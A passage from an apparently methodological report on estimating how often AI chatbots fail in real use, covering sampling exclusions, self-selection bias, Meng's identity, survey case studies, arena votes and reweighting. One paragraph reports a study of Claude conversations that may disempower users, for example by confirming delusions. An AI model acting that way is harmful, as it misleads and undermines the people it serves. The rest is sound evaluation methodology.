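The upper limit is now 0.61 percent instead of 0.74. Temporary chats are the smallest group but account for more than half of the addition, because the developer knows least about them and has allowed for a very high failure rate. The list therefore also shows where new evidence would help most. Each turn should appear in only one row, so that a temporary chat with an attached file isn't counted twice.

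### What company logs leave out

The logs behind OpenAI's replay study are among the best sampling frames used for an AI evaluation, and their exclusions are unusually well documented. Williams and colleagues left out opt-outs, Temporary Chats, attachments, staff and business traffic, and the coding agent Codex. The study also covers only the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, in conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

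How much these exclusions matter depends on the claim. If the claim is about ordinary people using the ChatGPT app, traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API (through which other software calls the model) is outside the target population, and removing employees makes the log more accurate. But leaving out people who withhold their data, Temporary Chats and conversations with attachments creates gaps, because they all belong to that population. If the claim is about "GPT-5.4 in use", every exclusion omits part of the target population.

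The main text of the study does not give the share of traffic that each exclusion removes, so a reader cannot apply the bounds. OpenAI could probably supply these figures, since it can count turns without anyone reading them. The failure rates in the missing groups would be much harder to find. People plausibly choose temporary chats for subjects they consider sensitive, and attachments can bring in long documents that the model handles badly, but neither point establishes how much the failure rates differ. Opting out is self-selection, which can bias a result even when few people do it.

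OpenAI's usage statistics, published as Signals, are the main public evidence about who uses ChatGPT, but they have similar gaps. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. It leaves out enterprise use and Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical work.

Within those consumer plans, the methodology that accompanied the first release excludes people who opted out of model training or gave an age under 18. It also excludes deleted conversations and everything from accounts that OpenAI had banned or their owners had deactivated. In the report that introduced Signals, OpenAI (2026) presents the exclusion of minors and opt-outs as a protection for users. It does protect them, but it also means that the statistics describe a narrower group than "ChatGPT users".

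For a safety evaluation, banned accounts may be the most important of these omissions. People banned for misuse have probably sent more dangerous requests than other users, and those requests were part of the system's actual use. Suppose these accounts send 1 percent of messages, and the model fails on 5 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. Leaving them out removes a third of the failures from the data and lowers the measured failure rate from 0.149 to 0.1 percent.

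The rules about age are harder to interpret. The methodology describes the data as coming from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, but also says that it excludes users who report an age under 18. The first wording excludes accounts with no declared age, while the second allows them. The README for the first release says that users with unreported ages are left out of the age statistics, which would be unnecessary if every account had a declared age. Under either rule, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult.

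People who use ChatGPT without logging in have no account on which to declare their age. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists them among the groups missing from the study by Chatterji and colleagues, along with business and education accounts.

Exclusions can also change between releases. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, quotes the README for version 3.0 of Signals, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The quoted passage mentions opt-outs and deleted accounts, but not banned accounts or deleted conversations. The sample has also grown from 100,000 to a million messages a month. An evaluator who compares releases should check whether the inclusion rules have changed, because a larger sample would not correct for a difference in the sampling frame.

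Some faults in a frame are easy to repair. OpenAI's logging system has not always sampled the same proportion of messages, so some days would count too heavily in an unweighted monthly average. In the first README, OpenAI describes weights, none larger than 1.5, that restore each day's true share of the month's messages. The weighting works because OpenAI knows how many messages people sent each day and has examples from every day. The same method can't account for people who opted out, because OpenAI has no examples of their messages.

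### How ChatGPT's users have changed

A sampling frame can stop being representative as different people start to use the product. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than a billion in August 2026.

Early ChatGPT users were mostly men. OpenAI does not ask for users' sex, so its researchers infer it from first names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, 37 percent had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52 percent in July 2025. The other figures in the table are based on message counts and come from Rijo's analysis of version 3.0 of Signals.

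| Group or type of use | Unit | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically feminine first names | Users | 37% (January 2024) | 52% (July 2025) |
| Typically feminine first names | Messages | 42.2% (July 2024) | 51.8% (September 2026) |
| Ages 18 to 24 | Messages | 39.3% (July 2024) | 30.6% (September 2026) |
| Ages 65 and over | Messages | 0.9% (July 2024) | 2.7% (September 2026) |
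| Work-related | Messages | 51.6% (July 2024) | 32.2% (September 2026) |
| Writing | Messages | 34.1% (July 2024) | 21.4% (September 2026) |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | Messages | 13.5% (July 2024) | 4.6% (September 2026) |
| Images and other media | Messages | 2.0% (July 2024) | 8.8% (September 2026) |

The two rows on first names cannot be joined into one series, because women and men may send different numbers of messages. Both rows also leave out many people. Under the first README's rule, a name counts only if more than 95 percent of the people who have it are of one sex, so the shares exclude users with names such as Robin. If unisex names are more common in some countries, those countries will have less influence on the figures.

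According to OpenAI's June 2026 analysis, weekly users have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia since July 2023. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. A test with only English prompts therefore misses the main language of over half the users. Even if we assume that the model fails at most twice as often in other languages, leaving out half the users raises the upper limit on the overall failure rate by 50 percent.

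Changes within countries can be faster than the global average. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, while in most of Southeast Asia it increased only slightly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that Japan rose from 43rd to 35th in messages per person in a single quarter. Such rankings show that the mix is changing, but an evaluator cannot use them as weights, because a small country can rank high and still send few messages in total.

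The effect on the overall failure rate depends on the change in percentage points, not the ratio. The share of messages from people aged 65 and over tripled, but it rose by only 1.8 points. If the model failed on 1 percent of their messages and 0.1 percent of everyone else's, this would raise the overall rate from 0.108 to 0.124 percent. The share of requests for images and other media rose by 6.8 points. With the same two failure rates, that would raise the overall rate from 0.118 to 0.179 percent, an increase of about half.

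An apparent change in use may partly reflect which products the data cover. The share of messages about programming, maths and data analysis has fallen by two-thirds, but OpenAI notes that technical work is probably moving to coding agents. Because Signals leaves out Codex, it may miss people who still write software with OpenAI's models. The replay study's rule against attachments probably excludes a larger share of traffic today than it would have in 2024, since some media requests ask ChatGPT to analyse an uploaded image.

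### Public conversations and benchmark prompts

Evaluators outside the large AI companies cannot use private logs, so they often use WildChat, a public dataset of volunteers' transcripts from 2023 and 2024. The volunteers used a free third-party chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, not the ChatGPT app, and explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations.

The sampling frame is therefore people who found this service, wanted what it offered and did not mind publishing their conversations. People who already paid for ChatGPT had less reason to use it, and anyone with a private medical worry had a good reason to avoid it. WildChat is also old. Even a perfect random sample of ChatGPT users from January 2024 would contain a much smaller share of women than the current user base, and its conversations would show how people wrote to much weaker models. Williams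 and colleagues do not expect WildChat to represent current use as well as OpenAI's recent logs do, but they find that it still gives some information about failure rates in ChatGPT.

WildChat also indirectly affects the Signals statistics. Language models assign each ChatGPT message to a topic. To avoid reading private messages, OpenAI checked the models' accuracy by comparing their labels with human judgments on WildChat conversations, which people had agreed to share. If the models make more mistakes on the kinds of conversation that WildChat lacks, this check will not reveal it, and the published shares of those topics could be wrong.

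Benchmarks of harmful requests are further from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from a website where people try out language models. One measure of similarity, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. The other uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

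| Average similarity | By shared words | By neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries, and the two methods agree closely. Some of this difference is expected, because prompts on a narrow subject resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mixture. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the average similarity between two real queries. If that is also about 0.05, the low similarity between benchmarks and real use partly reflects how varied real use is.

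Kaur also measured the distances between whole collections. They ranged from 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks, and from 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and real queries. The benchmarks are therefore about as far from each other as from real queries, and Kaur concludes that using both does not locate the real distribution any better than using one.

The formula for coverage bias requires a difference in failure rates, which none of these numbers measures. Two messages that share almost no words can get equally safe answers, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful reply. An evaluator can therefore use a similarity score to spot a missing group, but not to estimate how much the omission matters.

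Kaur also cautions that the comparison shows only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, which LMSYS-Chat-1M stands for. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks and requests that resemble misuse, some of them in other languages, in code or disguised as role-play. The benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send, as their designers intended. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur believes none exists and considers creating one more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

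## Estimating what self-selection does to the result

Even a complete list of users gives a skewed sample if users decide whether their conversations enter the data. Some switch off data sharing, some press a feedback button, and some volunteer for websites that compare chatbots. This is nonresponse rather than coverage error. Its effect on the measured failure rate depends on how strongly the decision to take part correlates with failure.

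### Response propensity and nonresponse bias

Give each conversation in the frame a response propensity π, the probability that it ends up in the data, and an outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each conversation then counts in proportion to its propensity, so the failure rate in the data will be close to the sum of πy divided by the sum of π. Subtracting the true failure rate gives the nonresponse bias:

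bias ≈ Cov(π, y) / π̄

Here π̄ is the mean propensity. The covariance is the average of πy minus the product of the averages of π and y, and it is negative if failing conversations are less likely than others to enter the data. If every propensity is either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the coverage bias, m(Rc − Rm).

In the running example, suppose the log includes 90 percent of routine chats and chats in less-tested languages, but only half of the long emotional conversations, because the people who have them often opt out. The mean propensity to enter the log is 0.86. The failure rate in the log is 0.34 percent instead of 0.41 percent, a bias of −0.07 percentage points.

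If every propensity were half as large, the covariance and the mean would both halve, and the failure rate in the log would still be 0.34 percent. A low response rate therefore does not cause bias by itself, and bias can occur even when the response rate is high. If a log kept 95 percent of all conversations but only half of the failing ones, its failure rate would be 0.22 percent.

### How absence can relate to failure

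In the simplest case, whether a conversation is missing from the sample is unrelated to whether the system failed in it. For example, a logging system that discards half of all conversations at random makes the sample smaller but does not change the expected failure rate. Statisticians call such data *missing completely at random*.

Some decisions to opt out may be almost unrelated to how often the model fails. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft offer ways to opt out of training, and Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would use chats for training unless people object. Many people presumably never change these settings, whatever they talk about. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of people using a chatbot with a privacy panel, one participant meant to opt out but kept sharing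 after reading the description of the setting. That decision depended on a few words in a pop-up window and is probably only weakly related to how often the chatbot fails that person. But three others opted out to protect their information from future use. If people with more to protect also have conversations that the model handles worse, their absence lowers the measured failure rate.

In other cases, absence from the sample is related to failure only through traits that the evaluator knows. Statisticians rather confusingly call this *missing at random*. Paid panels may fit this description. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) report in *Attention to Non-Adopters* that only 5 percent of US online crowdworkers had never used a chat model, whereas 66 percent of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. The questions differ slightly, but the gap is far too wide for the wording to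 explain. An evaluator who hires crowdworkers will therefore test the system almost entirely on people who already know how to use it.

Whether self-selection matters depends on the target population. A claim about current users can leave out people who never use chatbots, but a claim about next year's users should include those who will have started by then. In a survey of 230 people, Zhou and colleagues found that those who rarely or never used chat models were more than four times as likely as regular users to include physical tasks among their most important ones, and 60 percent more likely to include caregiving.

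The evaluator can ask panel members about their experience, education and typical tasks, and weight the results accordingly. But weights cannot correct for differences between panel members and users in the same group, which are likely among newcomers. Someone who earns money from online tasks but has never tried a chatbot is an unusual beginner, and may write clearer prompts than a retired person who struggles with typing.

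Finally, failure can influence who appears in the data, which makes the absent data *missing not at random*. Feedback buttons are the clearest example because people often press them in reaction to the response. Few responses get rated at all. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent.

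Suppose that 10 percent of users press a rating button after a failure, and 0.5 percent after any other response. If the true failure rate is 0.41 percent, 7.6 percent of the rated responses would be failures, more than 18 times the true rate. Sorting the ratings by topic or language would not correct this, because users in every group would still be more likely to rate failures.

Self-selection can also make failures that users like seem less common than they are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) flagged conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might disempower the user, for instance by confirming a delusion or scripting a personal decision. Among conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who searched only the thumbs-down ratings would miss many of these cases. The flagged share of rated conversations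 also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, but one explanation they list is a change in who gives feedback.

People who publish links to their chats also choose which ones to share based on content. *ShareChat* (2025), a paper on a dataset built from such links, warns that users probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

Researchers cannot tell from the recorded conversations alone whether known traits fully explain who is absent, so it helps to have some information about the absent people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of companion chatbots and asked them to donate their chat histories. The people who refused had also answered the survey, so the researchers could compare them with the 237 donors. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves.

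The researchers then adjusted their results with a *Heckman selection model*, which estimates the decision to donate and the outcome together and allows unmeasured causes to affect both. The model can in principle handle cases where donation depends on the outcome, but only by assuming a particular statistical form for the unmeasured causes. It works best with a variable that affects donation but not the outcome, which is often hard to find.

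### What response rates reveal

Pollsters long treated a high response rate as the main sign of a good survey. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, tested that belief by collecting 59 studies in which researchers could learn about the people who did not respond. For example, some researchers matched everyone in the sample to administrative records, and others went back to people who had first refused. The studies provided 959 estimates of nonresponse bias.

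The nonresponse rate explained only a few percent of the variation in the size of the bias. One reason is that a survey usually has a single response rate, but the bias often differed greatly between questions in the same survey. The bias depended more on whether the thing measured was related to people's reasons for taking part. For example, a survey about voting will attract people who are interested in politics and overstate turnout, but it may estimate dog ownership fairly well.

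For the same reason, one opt-in log can give an accurate rate for some failures and a misleading rate for others. People who withhold their conversations for privacy might get wrong answers about cooking as often as everyone else, but receive far more of the bad replies about self-harm. If a developer reports that 80 percent of users share their data, that figure limits how large the bias can be, but it isn't an estimate of the actual bias for any category of failure.

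### Meng's identity

The formula with propensities describes what happens on average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error in one particular dataset. Let R be 1 for each conversation that was recorded and 0 for each one that was not, and let f be the recorded share of the population. The failure rate in the data is the population average of RY divided by the average of R, where Y is the outcome. Hence

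error = mean(RY)/f − mean(Y) = Cov(R, Y)/f

A covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. Since R is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The identity requires no assumption about how people came to be in the data, although it does require the recorded outcomes to be correct. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if failing conversations are over-represented and negative if they are under-represented.

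In a random sample from a population of N, ρ typically has a magnitude of about 1/√N, or 0.0001 for 100 million conversations. When people select themselves, ρ does not necessarily shrink as the population grows, and even a small correlation can outweigh the benefit of a large sample.

To measure the damage, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error. For a random sample much smaller than the population, that error is σ² divided by the sample size. Setting it equal to the square of the error above gives an effective sample size of about

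n_eff = f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

Suppose that half of a population of 230 million is in the data and that ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would consider a weak correlation. The 115 million records then give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly sampled records.

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, had asked people how they planned to vote, and Meng measured its error by comparing their answers with the results in each state. Among respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, the correlation between taking part in the survey and supporting Donald Trump averaged about −0.005. The correlation between taking part and supporting Hillary Clinton was close to zero.

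Meng then imagined pooling the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which might together have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, those self-reports would be about as accurate as 400 from a random sample. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, although the usual formula would give 0.06 points.

This correlation implies a plausible difference in behaviour. If voters were evenly split, 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters would have answered the polls, against 1.05 percent of everyone else. The calculation assumes that people answered honestly and did not change their minds, and the overall response rate of 1 percent is a rough guess. But the state results support the claim that self-selection affected the polls. If the correlation ρ is the same in every state, errors measured in standard errors should grow with the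 square root of a state's population, giving a slope of 0.5 when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The slope was 0.44 for Trump's vote, with a standard error of 0.09, and 0.15 for Clinton's, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Large surveys of vaccination

Election polls are unusual because they can eventually be checked against the true result. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be checked in a similar way, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys of American adults.

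| Survey | How it found people | Typical responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to sampled households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the weekly Facebook survey data were equivalent to fewer than 10 random responses for estimating the national vaccination rate. By May, the Household Pulse survey had lost more than 99 percent of its effective sample size. The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's were too narrow to see on a graph and far from it.

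Size does not explain the difference, because two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the benchmark. Ipsos had recruited more carefully, and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Excluding the 21 people in this group from one wave raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point, moving it further from the truth. The Facebook survey had too few people without college degrees and did not weight by education. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse did weight by education and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May.

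The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey was less accurate than a designed survey about a tenth of its size. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most overestimated the rate, but seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated it. Evaluators should therefore hesitate to assume that self-selection always pushes a result in the same direction.

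Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to criticism of the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but argued that the tiny effective sample size applied only to estimates of a population average. The survey's purpose was to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have taken from nearly 4,000 random responses on one of the survey's worst dates to more than 70,000 early in the campaign.

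They also object that ρ combines several effects. If people misreport their vaccinations, the error enters ρ even when the sample is perfect. ρ also depends on how common the outcome is. When few people had been vaccinated, willing and unwilling people gave nearly the same answer, so it hardly mattered who responded. As vaccination spread, the same response habits produced a larger correlation and a larger error. Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ changes in this way, but note that the survey therefore also exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign, a trend it was meant to track.

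Both arguments apply to AI evaluation. Suppose failing conversations are always a quarter as likely as others to enter an opt-in log. If one model fails in 0.4 percent of conversations and another in 0.8 percent, the log will show about 0.1 and 0.2 percent. It preserves the models' ranking and the ratio between their failure rates, but it understates both rates and shrinks the difference between them to a quarter of its true size. The ranking is reliable only if users react to both models' failures in the same way.

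### A million opt-in conversations

Suppose that people hold 100 million conversations with the developer's chatbot in a month and share 1 million of them. The true failure rate is 0.41 percent, so the standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.0041 × 0.9959), or 0.064. If ρ is −0.005, then

error = −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.064 ≈ −0.0032

The shared conversations will show a failure rate of about 0.09 percent instead of 0.41 percent. The effective sample size is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.005²), or about 400.

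With 920 failures in a million conversations, the developer could use the exact binomial bound to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A random sample of 400 would typically contain one or two failures. If it contained two, the upper bound would be about 1.6 percent, which is imprecise but correct. The two datasets have the same expected error, but only the random sample's bound reflects how large that error is.

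A correlation of −0.005 represents a much stronger effect here than in the election, because for a yes-or-no outcome ρ depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how people behave. With a failure rate of 0.41 percent, it means that users share 0.22 percent of failing conversations and 1 percent of the others, a ratio of about 4.5. The correlation could not be much lower, since at −0.0064 the data would contain no failures. If users were only 10 percent less likely to share failing conversations, just as Trump's supporters were less likely to answer polls, the developer would see a failure rate of 0.37 percent, and the data would be about as accurate as a random sample of 24,000 conversations.

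Persuading more people to share may not help. If the developer collected 10 million conversations and the ratio stayed at 4.5, the failure rate in the data would still be 0.09 percent. The correlation would strengthen to about −0.017, canceling the gain from collecting a larger fraction of conversations.

### Bracketing the unseen correlation

The developer cannot calculate ρ from the shared conversations. All of them have R equal to 1, so they cannot show how recorded cases differ from unrecorded ones. Meng points out that this must be so, because anyone who could calculate ρ from the sample could use the identity to find the exact error and correct it.

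One way to learn about ρ is to compare the sample with the whole population on something known for both, as the CDC's count made possible for vaccination. A chatbot developer may be able to count some events in all traffic without anyone reading the conversations, such as how often an automatic safety filter is triggered. Suppose 0.8 percent of all conversations trigger the filter, but only 0.5 percent of the shared ones do. Conversations that trigger it are then about 0.62 times as likely as others to be shared. If the same were true of failures, the observed rate of 0.09 percent would imply a true rate of about 0.15 percent.

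This is an improvement, but the true rate in this hypothetical case is 0.41 percent. Failing conversations are even less likely to be shared than those with a filter event, and the filter data cannot reveal that. A mismatch with a benchmark on a related outcome can prove that a sample is skewed, but a match does not prove that the sample is accurate for other outcomes. Bradley and colleagues likewise caution that finding no evidence of bias does not show that a sample is unbiased.

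The benchmark can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming the CDC's figures were off by 5 or 10 percent in either direction. If the developer's filter count could be off by 10 percent, the implied failure rate would range from 0.13 to 0.16 percent.

A developer can also use an estimate from an earlier case where the true result later became known. Meng suggests using the correlations from one election as a starting point for the next. For AI systems, reusing the ratio between the sharing rates of failing and other conversations is probably safer, because ρ will change whenever a new model fails more or less often. Following up with a random sample of the people who did not share their conversations would give more direct evidence.

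Without a benchmark, the developer can vary the ratio and report the result for each value. The table starts from an observed rate of 0.09 percent in a sample of 1 million conversations out of 100 million.

| Failing conversations, compared with others | Implied true failure rate | ρ | Worth in random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely to be shared | 0.05% | +0.002 | 2,200 |
| Equally likely | 0.09% | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
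| Half as likely | 0.18% | −0.002 | 2,200 |
| A quarter as likely | 0.37% | −0.0046 | 480 |
| A tenth as likely | 0.91% | −0.009 | 130 |

The data fit every row equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the users. The claim "below 0.5 percent" would be false only if failing conversations were less than about 0.18 times as likely to be shared as other conversations.

### Voters on comparison sites

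Several public rankings of AI models are based on votes from volunteers. On a comparison site, or *arena*, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The French government has run such a site since October 2024, and by February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of who uses the site.

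Selection happens at several points. The site attracts people who are already interested in AI or digital tools, and its promotion through schools and similar institutions reinforces this. Science, technology and education account for 32 percent of the assigned topics, and health for about 3 percent. Visitors know that their prompts may be published, so they are often reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions. Some write short prompts to test the models rather than to get something done. Before publication, the site removes about 5 percent of conversations because they seem to contain personal data, which probably excludes some of the most personal exchanges.

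The site requires no account and does not collect visitors' age, occupation or education. This protects visitors and makes voting easy, but Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out weighting the votes to match the wider population. The missing information will matter more as the mix of visitors changes. A national digital-skills platform has added the site to its course on AI, and the team expects this to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. If the ranking changes that year, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is a change in the models or in who is voting.

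*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separates the two using votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known comparison site, where voters can say that both answers are bad instead of choosing a winner. The paper uses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall level of 17 percent.

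Among voters who took part over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. A change in who votes, such as enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later, would therefore not fully explain the rise. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month of delay. The rise remained after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI in general improved.

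The result for individual voters is less certain than the overall trend. The study identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. Only 6 percent of voters were seen over at least a month, although they cast 29 percent of the votes. These voters chose to keep coming back, and they may have become pickier faster than people who lost interest.

Rising standards are a measurement error, not a selection error, and would affect even a fixed, representative panel. An evaluator who counts "both are bad" votes as failures would conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. Most of this drift can be corrected because all the models share it. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

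The choice between two answers was more stable. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of the votes that named a winner. This fits Reinhart and Tibshirani's view that a self-selected sample can be more reliable for comparisons than for levels. But it shows only that later volunteers agreed with earlier ones. The most active 1 percent of voters cast 22 percent of the votes on these pairs, and people who never visit the site might rank the models differently.

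## Reweighting the sample to match the users

When a sample contains every kind of conversation but in the wrong proportions, a developer can often correct the measured failure rate by weighting the results, without running new tests.

### The weighting identity

Let q(x) be the share of inputs of kind x in the evaluation sample, p(x) their share in the target population, and r(x) the failure rate on inputs of that kind. The importance weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

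R = Σ p(x) r(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × r(x) = Σ q(x) w(x) r(x)

The mean loss in the target population therefore equals the mean of weight times loss in the sample. To estimate it, the developer multiplies each graded result by its weight and averages the products. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) proves the same identity for continuous inputs.

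The derivation needs two conditions. It uses the same r(x) throughout, so the system must fail on each kind of input at the same rate in the test as in use (covariate shift). It also divides by q(x), so the sample must be able to contain every kind of input that users send (overlap).

In the running example, the weights work out as follows.

| Group | Share of use / share of sample | Weight | Expected failures per 10,000 | Weighted failures |
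|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chats | 60 / 90 | 0.67 | 9 | 6 |
| Less-tested languages | 30 / 9 | 3.33 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Long emotional conversations | 10 / 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All | | 1 on average | 15.5 | 41 |

Reweighting raises the estimate from 0.155 to 0.41 percent, which is the true rate. It also makes the estimate less precise, because one extra failure in an emotional conversation now changes it by 0.1 percentage points.

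The weights are accurate only if the usage shares behind them are accurate. Suppose the developer mistakenly believes that emotional conversations make up 5 percent of use instead of 10, and routine chats 65 percent instead of 60. The weighted estimate is then 0.315 percent. Enabe and Provasi show that the resulting error equals the sample average of each conversation's loss multiplied by the error in its weight. A larger test does not reduce this error.

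Whether covariate shift holds also depends on how a "kind of input" is defined. If x is everything the model receives, it holds almost automatically, since a fixed model with a fixed grader will fail equally often on identical inputs wherever they come from. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses this observation to predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one. But most long messages occur only once, so nobody can measure how common each one is. Developers have to describe inputs by coarser traits such as language, topic and length, and assume that the failure rate depends on nothing else that differs between the test and real use.

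### Post-stratification on known cells

The calculation in the table is an example of *post-stratification*. The developer sorts the test cases into cells and weights each case by its cell's share of use divided by that cell's share of the sample. This is equivalent to averaging the cells' failure rates, weighting each rate by the cell's share of use.

Post-stratification requires the true share of every cell. A developer with access to logs can estimate these shares by having a language model label a random set of conversations by language and topic, without grading any responses. Outside evaluators have to rely on whatever statistics the developer publishes.

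The number of cells grows quickly. Twenty languages, ten topics and four lengths make 800 cells, so a test of 10,000 prompts averages 12.5 per cell and probably leaves many cells empty. In *balance*, a guide to Meta's free software for weighting surveys, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) warn that a few cases in sparse cells can get very large weights. Merging cells avoids this but puts a wider mix of conversations in each cell. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) calls post-stratification "no silver bullet" because it depends on accurate cell sizes and on a sample that is representative within each cell.

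### Raking to separate totals

A developer may know how common each trait is among users but not how common each combination of traits is. For example, one report may give the languages people use and another the types of conversation they have, but neither gives the number of emotional conversations in each language. The developer can still reweight the sample by *raking*, or iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match.

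Another example is a chatbot for which 60 percent of real use is in English and 10 percent is emotional conversations. The table shows the first two steps.

| | Real use | Sample | After step 1: match languages | After step 2: match types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, routine | unknown | 80% | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| English, emotional | unknown | 4% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Other languages, routine | unknown | 15% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
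| Other languages, emotional | unknown | 1% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| All English | 60% | 84% | 60% | 59.7% |
| All other languages | 40% | 16% | 40% | 40.3% |
| All routine | 90% | 95% | 94.6% | 90% |
| All emotional | 10% | 5% | 5.4% | 10% |

Step 1 multiplies the English cells by 60/84 and the others by 40/16. Step 2 multiplies the routine cells by 90/94.6 and the emotional cells by 10/5.4, which moves the language totals slightly off target. After a third step, every total is within 0.01 points of its target. *Auxiliary information* (2018) works through a similar example with two rows and three columns, which takes seven steps.

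Raking matches the known totals but takes the relationship between the traits from the sample. Here it estimates that emotional conversations in other languages make up 4.6 percent of use, though the totals would allow anything from 0 to 10 percent. Suppose routine chats fail 0.1 percent of the time in English and 0.5 percent in other languages, while emotional conversations fail 1 percent of the time in English and 4 percent in other languages. The raked estimate of the overall failure rate is then 0.47 percent, but the true rate could be as low as 0.35 percent if all emotional conversations are in English, or as high as 0.61 percent if they are all in other languages.

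*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) shows how to find this range for any number of traits. A standard optimisation program finds the lowest and highest results that any set of cell shares matching the known totals could give. For Swiss referendums, Marbach found the bounds narrow enough to separate regions with high support for a proposal from those with low support.

The range is wide when a combination of traits raises the failure rate more than the separate traits would suggest. In the example, being in another language adds 0.4 percentage points to the failure rate of routine chats but 3 points to that of emotional conversations. If it added 0.4 points to both, every set of cell shares would give an overall failure rate of 0.35 percent, and the missing information would not matter. An evaluator who suspects that a particular combination is dangerous should therefore try to count directly how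 often it occurs.

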